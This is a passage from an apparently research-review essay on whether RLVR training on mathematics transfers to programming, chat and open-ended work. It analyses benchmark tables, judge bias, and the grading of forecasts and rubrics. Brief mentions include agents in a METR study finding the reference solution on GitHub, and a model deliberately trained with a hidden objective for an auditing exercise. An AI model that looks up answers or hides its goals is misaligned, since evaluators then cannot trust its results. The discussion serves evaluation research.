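In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues asked whether the training method affects transfer. They first tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their scores outside mathematics more consistently than those trained by imitation, but the models also differed in size, data and architecture.

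They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One model imitated correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The other trained with GRPO and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives some of the scores:

| Test | Base model | Imitation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
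| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they calculate

relative gain = (trained score − base score) / base score

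The index is the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. Zero means no transfer, and a negative value means scores rose in mathematics but fell outside it. For the RLVR model, the index was 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning.

Because the index divides by the base score, it is very sensitive to weak baselines. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, so reaching 65.4% is a relative gain of 511%, compared with 35% for GPQA. Recalculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is about 84, but it falls to 15 without ACPBench. The index for tests that need little reasoning falls from 29 to 5 without CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0%. Imitation raised the ACPBench score slightly more than RLVR did, so the gain isn't specific to RLVR. The base model's low score there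 may again reflect poor formatting more than poor planning.

The comparison on LiveCodeBench is more reliable. With the same base model and pool of mathematics problems, RLVR raised the score by 10.9 points and imitation lowered it by 7.8. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model wrote itself, while imitation pushes it towards another model's style. They measured how far the models moved with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. On an instruction-following test, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RLVR model and 0.283 for a second imitation model, trained on solutions written without long reasoning.

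This is good evidence that imitation on mathematics can damage other skills, though some of the damage may be unreadable output, since forgetting is an unlikely explanation for near-zero scores on CoQA and HaluEval. It is weaker evidence that the verifier's information transfers, because a run with random rewards would also train on the model's own answers and might preserve its other skills just as well. The 10.9-point gain in programming could be transfer or elicitation, and a comparison with imitation doesn't distinguish between them.

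### Which confounds the studies controlled

The table covers the controlled experiments but not the surveys of published models. Within each experiment, all the runs compared started from the same base model, so they did not differ in earlier training. Results from a single model family may still reflect what those models had learned in earlier training.

| Study | Base models in the transfer tests | Random-reward control | Clean tests | Repeated runs |
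|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One Qwen-based model, with a Llama check | None reported | Removed overlap with their own training data, but used public tests | AIME and AMC tests only |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen, with Llama on GSM8K and MATH | None reported | Yes, except GSM8K and MATH | Three, possibly of the test only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen, two sizes | None reported | New zebra puzzles, otherwise mostly public tests | Repeated sampling on small tests |
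| Tan and colleagues | Qwen, seven sizes | None reported | Mostly public tests | Three per configuration |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen, one size | None reported, but an imitation run | Public tests, including AIME 2025 | None reported |

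## Does training on checkable answers improve open-ended work?

Unlike the tests in the previous section, open-ended tasks have no answer keys. Yin and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on transfer to these tasks, which they first posted in May 2026 under the title *GRLO* and have since revised. Models trained with a verifier are usually trained on different prompts from models trained on human preferences, so it is hard to tell whether the prompts or the rewards cause any difference between them. This experiment varies the prompts and the rewards separately.

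### Three kinds of prompt, two kinds of reward

Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and made 15 passes through about 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts were competition problems. The web prompts covered more subjects but still had a single reference answer, such as the work done by friction when someone drags a 150 kg mass for 10 metres. The chat prompts were ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. A verifier can't score the chat prompts, which leaves five combinations:

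| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The judge here was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the reference replies came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rates include a statistical correction for length.

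Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains in mathematics and programming hardly depend on the prompts or the reward, while the quality of open-ended replies depends on both. The prompts affect that quality more. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Then replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts adds another 26.9.

For transfer, the relevant AlpacaEval result is the 25.6-point rise after training on mathematics with a verifier. The 61.2% came from a run trained on chat with rewards for replies that people tend to prefer, so it is not a transfer result.

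### Length, style and format

Longer replies do not explain that rise, because the two verifier runs' replies on AlpacaEval averaged 434 to 440 tokens, compared with 668 for the base model. Correcting for length also makes little difference to the mathematics run's win rate, which was 30.8% before the correction. It makes more difference for the chat run, which wrote longer replies and won 68.8% of comparisons before the correction.

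Yin and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and adjusted its scores for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The adjustment lowered the scores of the runs with chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the ranking. They then used a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same instructions and reference replies. This guards against one judge's quirks, but not against a preference that both judges share.

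Their argument against formatting as an explanation is weaker. It rests on the MATH-500 error counts described earlier, in which training mostly reduced reasoning errors. But they counted degenerate output as a reasoning error, including answers that repeat the same few characters or merely restate the problem. A model that learned to stop doing this would appear to reason better. The analysis also covers only MATH-500, so it can't show what improved on AlpacaEval.

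### Learning to hold a conversation

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not answer a request. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier. The model had learned to finish its replies, which helps with almost any request and has little to do with mathematics.

The Arena-Hard scores allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The base model scored 26.5%. General-Reasoner-4B, a published model trained from the same base on checkable questions in many subjects, scored 65.0%. If the base model lost every comparison in which its reply hit the limit, and all comparisons count equally, it won about 36% of the rest. But Arena-Hard counts a heavy defeat three times, so its score on the rest could be as high as 54%. If the replies that hit the limit would have been as good as the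 others had the model known when to stop, learning to stop explains about 25% to 70% of the 38.5-point gain. Other bad habits of base models could explain more of it.

The timing of the gains also suggests elicitation. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model won 3.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons. After five passes it won 27.2%, and the next ten passes added only 2.7 points. Its HumanEval score fell from 58.5% before training to 7.3% after one pass, then rose to 81.1% after five. The model can't have lost its ability to program and then regained it from mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues say that the scores after one pass mostly reflect how quickly the model learns the response format in each run. The chat run, by contrast, kept improving, from 42.4% after five passes to 61.2% after fifteen.

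A better test of transfer would start from a model that can already converse. The two versions of the study together include five starting models that trained on mathematics with a verifier:

| Starting model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6% | 79.8% | 4.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71.0% | 80.4% | 12.8% | 23.6% |
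| Qwen2.5-3B base | 47.4% | 63.0% | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after 5,000 example replies | 9.6% | 46.8% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 23.3% |

The first and last rows come from the revised version and the others from the original, so only comparisons within a row are safe. All three Qwen base models improved on AlpacaEval. The two Llama models, which had already had some training in conversation, hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 2.5 points, which could be chance. It also answered only 16 more MATH-500 questions correctly, so it had little new skill to transfer. The other Llama model gained 37 points in mathematics and none in chat. Because it started so low, some of those 37 points probably came from learning to state answers properly, which didn't help its chat replies either.

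This comparison is flawed because the models differ in family as well as in earlier training. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) helps because its models also descend from Qwen. They are Qwen3 models that NVIDIA trained on examples and then put through several stages of reinforcement learning. All three could already converse well when the mathematics stage began, scoring 86% to 90% on Arena-Hard. That stage raised their AIME 2025 scores by 1.0 to 7.9 points and lowered their Arena-Hard scores by 0.9 to 2.3. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes most such small changes to noise and the choice of checkpoint. The models had little room to improve on Arena-Hard, but nothing suggests that mathematics training made their replies better.

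Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, found the same with lower starting scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 mathematics problems and tested it on chat, creative writing and research questions, averaging the scores of three LLM judges. The model's mathematics average rose from 53.5 to 61.7, while its average on the judged tests went from 37.9 to 37.0. Longer training might have had a larger effect, since they trained only a small set of added parameters and made one pass through the data, but this was enough to improve mathematics.

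The large gain on AlpacaEval appears when the starting model is a base model, and mostly or entirely disappears when the model can already converse. We would expect this pattern from elicitation. If mathematics training improved the content of open-ended replies, it should also have helped the models that could already converse.

### Why the mathematics scores hardly differ

In the revised experiment, training on chat with a reward model raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, and training on mathematics with a verifier raised it by 8.2, a difference of three questions out of 500. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the model can't have learned much new mathematics from them.

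This could be transfer from chat to mathematics, or elicitation of abilities the base model already had. *GRLO* proposed that open-ended training "can unlock the general conversational capabilities" of a base model and that the gains then carry over to reasoning, but "unlock" itself describes elicitation. If the base model can solve about 80% of MATH-500 when it works carefully and completes its answers, any reward that encourages those habits would raise its score to about that level. The two runs would then end at the same score because they started from the same model, whatever the model learned from either reward.

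A random-reward control would help separate these explanations, but Yin and colleagues report none. The closest comparison used the same mathematics problems in the same order and changed only the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered scores by one point on MATH-500 and 1.8 points on HumanEval, so checking answers exactly added little. However, a reward model can often give sound solutions higher scores, so its rewards are far from random.

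Random rewards might well have worked here. The runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward to get the advantage, whereas GRPO compares answers within a group. PPO uses the same clipping as GRPO, set here to 0.2, and the runs made four updates from each batch of answers. The clipping bias that Shao and colleagues described could therefore have occurred, though they demonstrated it only with GRPO.

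The pass@k results don't settle the matter either. Across all 90 competition problems, the base model did not catch up with the trained models within 32 attempts. But it beat both on the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, which are newer than the model, solving 36.7% compared with 30.0% for the mathematics run and 26.7% for the chat run. That is a lead of only two or three problems, but the AIME results provide no evidence that training added new abilities.

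The gain from chat training may also be specific to this setup. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts alone, its average on the judged tests rose from 37.9 to 45.1, but its mathematics average fell from 53.5 to 51.6. Their run was much shorter and used a different reward model.

The measurements in *GRLO* also changed substantially between versions. In the original, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1% on HumanEval, so the chat run appeared to gain almost 79 points. In the revision, the same base model scored 58.5% and the gain was about 24 points. Training on mathematics prompts with the reward model produced an AlpacaEval score of 10.2% in the original and 34.3% in the revision. Because the score more than tripled between versions, the size of the effect isn't precisely known. Both the training and the tests changed, so the reason for the increase is unclear.

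### Creative writing

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, conclude that skills from RLVR do not generalise well to open-ended tasks. They found that models trained on mathematics did worse at chat and creative writing than models they had trained on chat prompts with a reward model. Three of the four mathematics models had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so only one of them, SimpleRL-Zoo, is a test of RLVR. Its scores look quite different beside those of its own base model:

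| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (−100 to 100) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 4.5 | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| Base after mathematics training (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 35.4 | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Base after imitating 6,000 example replies | 28.8 | −0.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1 | 22.2 | 49.8 |

WildBench is a set of real user requests. SimpleRL-Zoo scored far higher than its base model on all three tests, much as Qwen3-4B-Base improved in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. It is a little worse at conversation than Alibaba's own chat version and slightly better at creative writing. Whether mathematics training appears to transfer here therefore depends on which of these two models is the baseline.

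The third row shows that a base model can easily make most of these gains. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base model to imitate 6,000 replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It came close to SimpleRL-Zoo on two tests and beat it on creative writing. Imitation was less effective in *GRLO*, where 5,000 examples from an older public collection raised Qwen3-4B-Base only from 1.6% to 7.6% on AlpacaEval. The quality of the examples probably matters, so learning to reply at all can't explain all of the gains.

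Mathematics training may harm creative writing. Zhang and colleagues trained two models in stages, first on following instructions and then on chat and mathematics in either order. When mathematics came last, Qwen3-4B scored 39.8 on creative writing, compared with 45.0 before any training and 48.1 when chat came last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.4, 43.5 and 46.8 in the same three conditions. On research questions, both models did slightly better when mathematics came last, so an average over such tests can hide changes in opposite directions. But each order had only one training run, and the results after each stage are averages over all three tests, so they don't show when creative writing got worse.

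*R2-Write* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It compares released reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series, with counterparts that answer without long reasoning. Reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than on mathematics tests. Because these models had many kinds of training, the comparison shows how much long reasoning helps writing but can't isolate the effect of training with a mathematics verifier.

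### Preferred replies and sound arguments

Even a gain free of confounds on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or WildBench would leave much unanswered about whether training on checkable answers improves open-ended work, because these tests measure which reply a judge prefers in a conversation. If a user asks whether a small firm should take over a rival, for example, a judge can prefer the reply that is clearer and covers more considerations without noticing that its main argument fails.

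Zhang and colleagues used ResearchQA, the test in these experiments that comes closest to measuring research judgement. It draws research questions from survey articles in 75 fields and grades answers against lists of criteria. This rewards knowing what a field has established, which is easier than deciding what to believe when the evidence is incomplete. None of these experiments measured transfer to forecasting or to building a legal argument.

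None of them asked people with relevant expertise to grade the effect of training with a verifier, either. In Bhaskar and colleagues' human evaluation, their model beat a version trained without reasoning and a much larger Llama model. But they trained their model on chat prompts with a reward model, so the result supports their method and doesn't show whether RLVR on mathematics improves open-ended replies.

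### What developers claim and what they do

Amodei says developers already see substantial generalisation to tasks nobody can verify. He is describing much larger training runs than those in the controlled experiments, which used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the experiments' results may not hold at that scale. But outsiders can't test his claim by rerunning the training with a different reward.

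Published training recipes show that developers also train models directly for open-ended work. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early version of that model gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek later fine-tuned the model on both reasoning and other data, and credits this stage for the finished model's writing ability. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains on writing itself, using a model that compares two texts and scores each from 0 to 10.

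NVIDIA's largest gains on Arena-Hard, between 16 and 20 points, came from a training stage that used a reward model. The same stage raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by about 10 points, although NVIDIA had excluded mathematics and competitive programming from the stage's prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes part of the programming gain to less repetition and wordiness, which left more of a limited token budget for reasoning and required no new programming skill.

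Training against a verifier can also make open-ended work worse. In NVIDIA's early experiments, rewarding a model only for following checkable instructions made its replies match human preferences less well. The verifier gave a badly written summary full marks as long as it stayed under 300 words. NVIDIA reduced the problem in one set of models by adding a reward model's score to the verifier's.

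These recipes fit Bowkis and colleagues' rival explanation that models write well because developers train them to. They don't refute Amodei, since a developer would train directly on writing and chat even if training on mathematics and code had already improved both a little.

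## How can reasoning without a checkable answer be tested?

Nobody has an answer key for whether a small firm should take over a rival, so a test of that kind of reasoning needs a substitute. Researchers can have professionals compare finished work blind, or have a language model compare it. Experts can list what a good answer should contain. Researchers can also ask about something that hasn't happened yet, or something that only the experimenter knows. All of these have been tried, but most benchmarks still use answers that a program can match.

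### Why such tests are scarce

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Many benchmarks used more than one scoring method:

| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Match with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
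| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Fewer than one benchmark in twenty relied entirely on an LLM judge or entirely on human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. LLM judges have probably become more common since 2024. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) says recent open-ended benchmarks have started using them, but *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) still calls tasks with unambiguously right or wrong outputs the "backbone" of evaluation.

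This is partly because benchmark designers need reliable scores and select questions that produce them. *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates science questions, checks whether each question has exactly one answer that a program can match. It rejects a question if two equally faithful ways of solving it lead to different answers. That rule makes scoring dependable, but it also removes questions that would require a scientist to decide which method to trust. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) likewise lists verifiability among the marks of a good task. It draws on Terminal Bench, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, in which a program must check whether the agent succeeded.

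Expert time is the other constraint. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work by AI models with work by people in the same occupation, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Testing one model therefore required 1,980 comparisons, about a year of full-time work for one person. By contrast, a program can mark the 500 answers in MATH-500 almost at once.

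Expert graders often disagree. Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time. Some disagreements are mistakes, but others may have no right answer. For example, one client might want a shorter memo and another a more thorough one. Experts also disagreed in Bean and colleagues' review. When two of them classified the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

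### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Researchers can compare the two kinds of scoring directly on software, because a program can test whether code works and a person can judge whether it is good enough to use. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent could not see the projects' own tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

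Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete a whole task. Problems with test coverage, documentation and formatting were about as common in the submissions that failed the tests, so passing revealed little about these aspects of quality, though four submissions are too few to be sure.

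METR connects this gap to RLVR, because models trained on what a program can score may improve more on those parts of a task than on the rest. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because METR didn't compare models trained with and without a verifier. METR also chose issues that came with many good tests, and these may be more clearly defined than most programming work.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with four people who maintain the projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches.

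METR used that 68% to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and maintainers would not have merged about half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, so a study that ignored disagreement among experts would have overstated it by 11 points.

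The gap may also be growing. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, as we would expect if training mostly improved what tests can measure. But this trend is barely distinguishable from noise, and it shrinks when METR counts only models that were the best available when released. METR adds that the models, unlike human developers, had one attempt and no feedback, so better prompting might fix many of the faults.

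Another approach is to measure whether AI speeds up people's work. An earlier METR trial, the source of the 18 issues, found that experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI tools in early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but in February 2026 it called the new data unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

### Blind comparison by professionals

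GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. One task asks an accountant for the profit-and-loss statement of a music tour. The graders work in the relevant occupation and see the request, the source files and the unlabelled results. In the 2025 study, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time.

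This measures whether a professional would prefer the finished product, which is a better test of real usefulness than a chat benchmark. But the tasks are fully specified, so they don't test whether a model can work out what the problem is. The comparison also isn't completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

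Appearance also strongly affected the results. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and lost mainly through formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to check its work, including how the pages looked. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, cut serious formatting errors in its slides from 86% to 64%, and raised its win rate with human experts by 5 points. The 5-point gain isn't purely cosmetic, because the prompt also asked the model to check for correctness, but the model's parameters had not changed. A training run that taught the same habits would appear to have improved the model's professional judgement.

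Researchers were still using GDPval in 2026, though not always with its expensive professional graders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in September on how GPT-6 Astra works through the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the professionals with an LLM judge. It tested three LLMs in this role, and pairs of them gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. That is slightly above the 71% for human experts, but language models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

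### Preference judged by a language model

LLM judges are cheap enough to use for comparing thousands of replies, and they do well when they have a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 models reached the top tier of agreement with human graders when scoring answers against a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a small Qwen model could match answers to a reference about as well as people do.

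Without the reference, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right. The same paper tested this on science and general-knowledge questions with known answers that the judge did not see. Judges without references agreed less well with human graders, and over 80% of the stronger judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. A model that learns to make its wrong answers more plausible will therefore score higher with such judges.

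Truly open-ended work has no reference answer to give the judge, so we can't use a result from *Judge's Verdict* to predict how well the same model would compare two business plans.

### Lists of criteria

A rubric breaks an expert's idea of a good answer into separate items. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and a language model checks which criteria each reply meets. One criterion might award points for telling the user to seek emergency care, and another might deduct points for recommending an unsafe dose. Separate criteria make grading easier because the model only has to check whether a reply contains a particular thing.

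A rubric measures how much of the experts' list appears in the answer. Suppose the rubric for the takeover question gives a point each for discussing debt, staff, customers and competition law. A reply that mentions all four gets full marks even if it recommends a ruinous purchase. A reply also gets no credit for noticing a fatal problem that isn't on the list. Long replies have more chances to meet each criterion. Experts can add an item for the conclusion, but only if they agree on what the conclusion should be.

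Written standards can also be stricter than they look. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers checked 58 verdicts by an automated grader on programming tasks. They rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description left out details found in the original developer's patch. A transfer study that used such a grader could miss a real improvement because a solution differed from the expected one.

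Programs that check outcomes can also give wrong verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited tests in which agents operate a computer and found that 15.3% of the failures it examined were wrong verdicts. One agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the books the task asked for. Another failed a task about battery charge on a machine that had no battery information to find. A checkable answer reduces the need for judgement, but someone still has to decide what the checker should accept.

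### Forecasts

A forecast has no answer when the model makes it, but it gets one later. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about future events and compares language models with human forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score,

score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

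Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's taste or reward a confident tone. However, a single result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. The less accurate forecaster will still score better if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It would take hundreds of separate questions to tell the two apart.

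Researchers could avoid waiting for forecasts to resolve by asking about past events, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. Forecasts also test only judgements that a clear event can settle. A model can predict whether a merger will go through, but no later event will show whether its argument against the merger was sound. Once developers train models on resolved forecasts, forecasting becomes another domain with verifiable rewards, so a gain there would no longer be evidence of transfer to unverified work.

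### Answers known only to the experimenter

An experimenter can also create the problem and keep the answer secret. In an auditing exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the objective. The teams had to decide what to look at and what the evidence meant, but the organisers knew whether each team's conclusion was right.

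The same design would suit a transfer experiment. A researcher could plant a flaw in a dataset and ask a model to assess a study that relies on it, both before and after mathematics training. The two reviews might be equally polished even if only one identifies the flaw. This is one of the few ways to measure judgement without relying on a grader's preferences.

The main weakness of planted problems is that they may not resemble natural ones. A model could learn to look for the kinds of errors that experimenters tend to insert, or get no credit for finding a real flaw that the experimenter overlooked. The answer also has to stay secret. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR had to discard those runs.

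### What judges reward besides quality

Most tests of open-ended work still depend on a judge's preference, which can be influenced by things other than quality. For example, a longer reply gives the judge more to approve of. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by estimating how the judge's choices vary with the difference in length, then calculating what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. This can correct too much, since some longer replies are better because they contain more. It also doesn't correct for other features of the writing, such as formatting, which Arena-Hard does adjust for.

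There is no standard correction for confidence. Tu and colleagues report that reasoning models often state high confidence even when they are wrong. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On their factual test, the error was 0.598 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was 12.5% accurate, and 0.684 for a related model trained with reinforcement learning, which was 10.0% accurate. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 72% and 78%. A judge who didn't know the answers could easily have preferred the second model.

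Imitation had much the same effect as blank answers, with an error of 0.692. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 (0.317 compared with 0.496).

RLVR tends to change the same features that mislead judges. It reinforces the numbered steps and firm last line of an accepted answer along with the reasoning, and it usually doesn't reward admitting doubt. These habits can carry over to a business plan even if no reasoning skill does, and the judge would then report transfer when only the style had changed.

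Judges may also favour text from their own model family. A model gives high probability to text like its own, and it may rate text higher because the phrasing is familiar. This matters for transfer because researchers often use a judge from the same family as the model they train.

Yin and colleagues did this when they used a Qwen judge on models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again:

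| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a verifier | 29.9% | 8.9% | 64.2% | 32.8% |
| Web questions with a verifier | 35.1% | 11.4% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 61.2% | 21.9% | 79.4% | 40.5% |

The order stayed the same, so the advantage of chat training doesn't depend on the Qwen judge, but the measured size of the transfer from mathematics does. The AlpacaEval gain was 25.6 points with the Qwen judge. Yin and colleagues didn't have Gemini judge the base model, but since a score can't be below zero, the gain with Gemini could have been at most 8.9 points.

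This doesn't prove that the Qwen judge favoured its own family, because Gemini may have been stricter or given higher marks to the GPT-4 replies that the models had to beat. To measure family preference, researchers would need judges and competing models from at least two families. If each family's models did better with judges from their own family, strictness alone could not explain it.

A judge's scores can also shift with its prompt, so Tu and colleagues recommend a stress test in which researchers have the judge score the same replies with several prompts or in several orders, then publish how much the scores vary. This would reveal an unstable judge, but not one that consistently prefers confident writing.

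### How grader errors change the result

Even a judge with no bias makes real improvements look smaller. Suppose the trained model's reply is truly better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks the better reply 70% of the time. The trained model wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The observed win rate is 54%, so a true lead of 10 points over an even split appears as 4. In general, if the judge is right with probability a and the trained model is truly better with probability t,

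observed win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (t − 0.5)

If a judge picks the better of two answers only half the time, a model will win about 50% of its comparisons however much it has improved. A more accurate judge who still makes random errors will shrink the model's measured lead, and a smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. A flat score on a judged test is therefore weak evidence against transfer unless we know how accurate the judge is.

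The GDPval figures give a rough idea of how accurate graders are. If one piece of work in each pair is always better, and two experts each identify it independently with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 71% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which implies, on the same assumptions, that it is right about 75% of the time. If the true win rate were 60%, one expert's judgments would give about 56% and the automated grader's about 55%. The accuracy estimates ignore ties and are too high if the graders share a bias.

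A bias can also create a gain from nothing. Suppose the two models are equally good, but training has made one of them sound more confident. The judge picks the better reply 85% of the time when it comes from the trained model, but only 55% of the time when it comes from the base model. Its average accuracy is still 70%, yet the trained model wins

0.85 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.65

of the comparisons. This judge reports a 65% win rate for a model that hasn't improved, while the unbiased one reported 54% for a model that had.

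Average accuracy can't reveal the difference between these two judges. Researchers would have to measure accuracy separately for comparisons that the trained model should win and those that it should lose, using a sample that experts have also graded. If those two accuracies are a and b, then

true win rate = (observed win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.65 + 0.55 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.55 − 1), or 50%, which removes the false gain. But the correction is only as accurate as the experts' grades, and the experts in GDPval also responded to formatting.

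## What do models with a known training history show?

Many doubts about RLVR studies arise because the models' earlier training is secret. Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so when a Qwen model gets better at programming after training on mathematics, researchers can't tell how much programming skill it already had and rarely used. Researchers can address this by training a model from scratch on generated data, or by inventing a task and teaching an existing model its basic parts. They then know what the model had seen of the task before reinforcement learning, and they can vary that exposure while keeping everything else the same.

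Controlling the training history limits these studies to tiny models trained from scratch, because pretraining a large model again for every variation would cost too much. The tasks also have to be simple enough for a researcher to list every skill they require, which in practice means arithmetic puzzles and operations on strings of letters.

### Zoo problems and school problems

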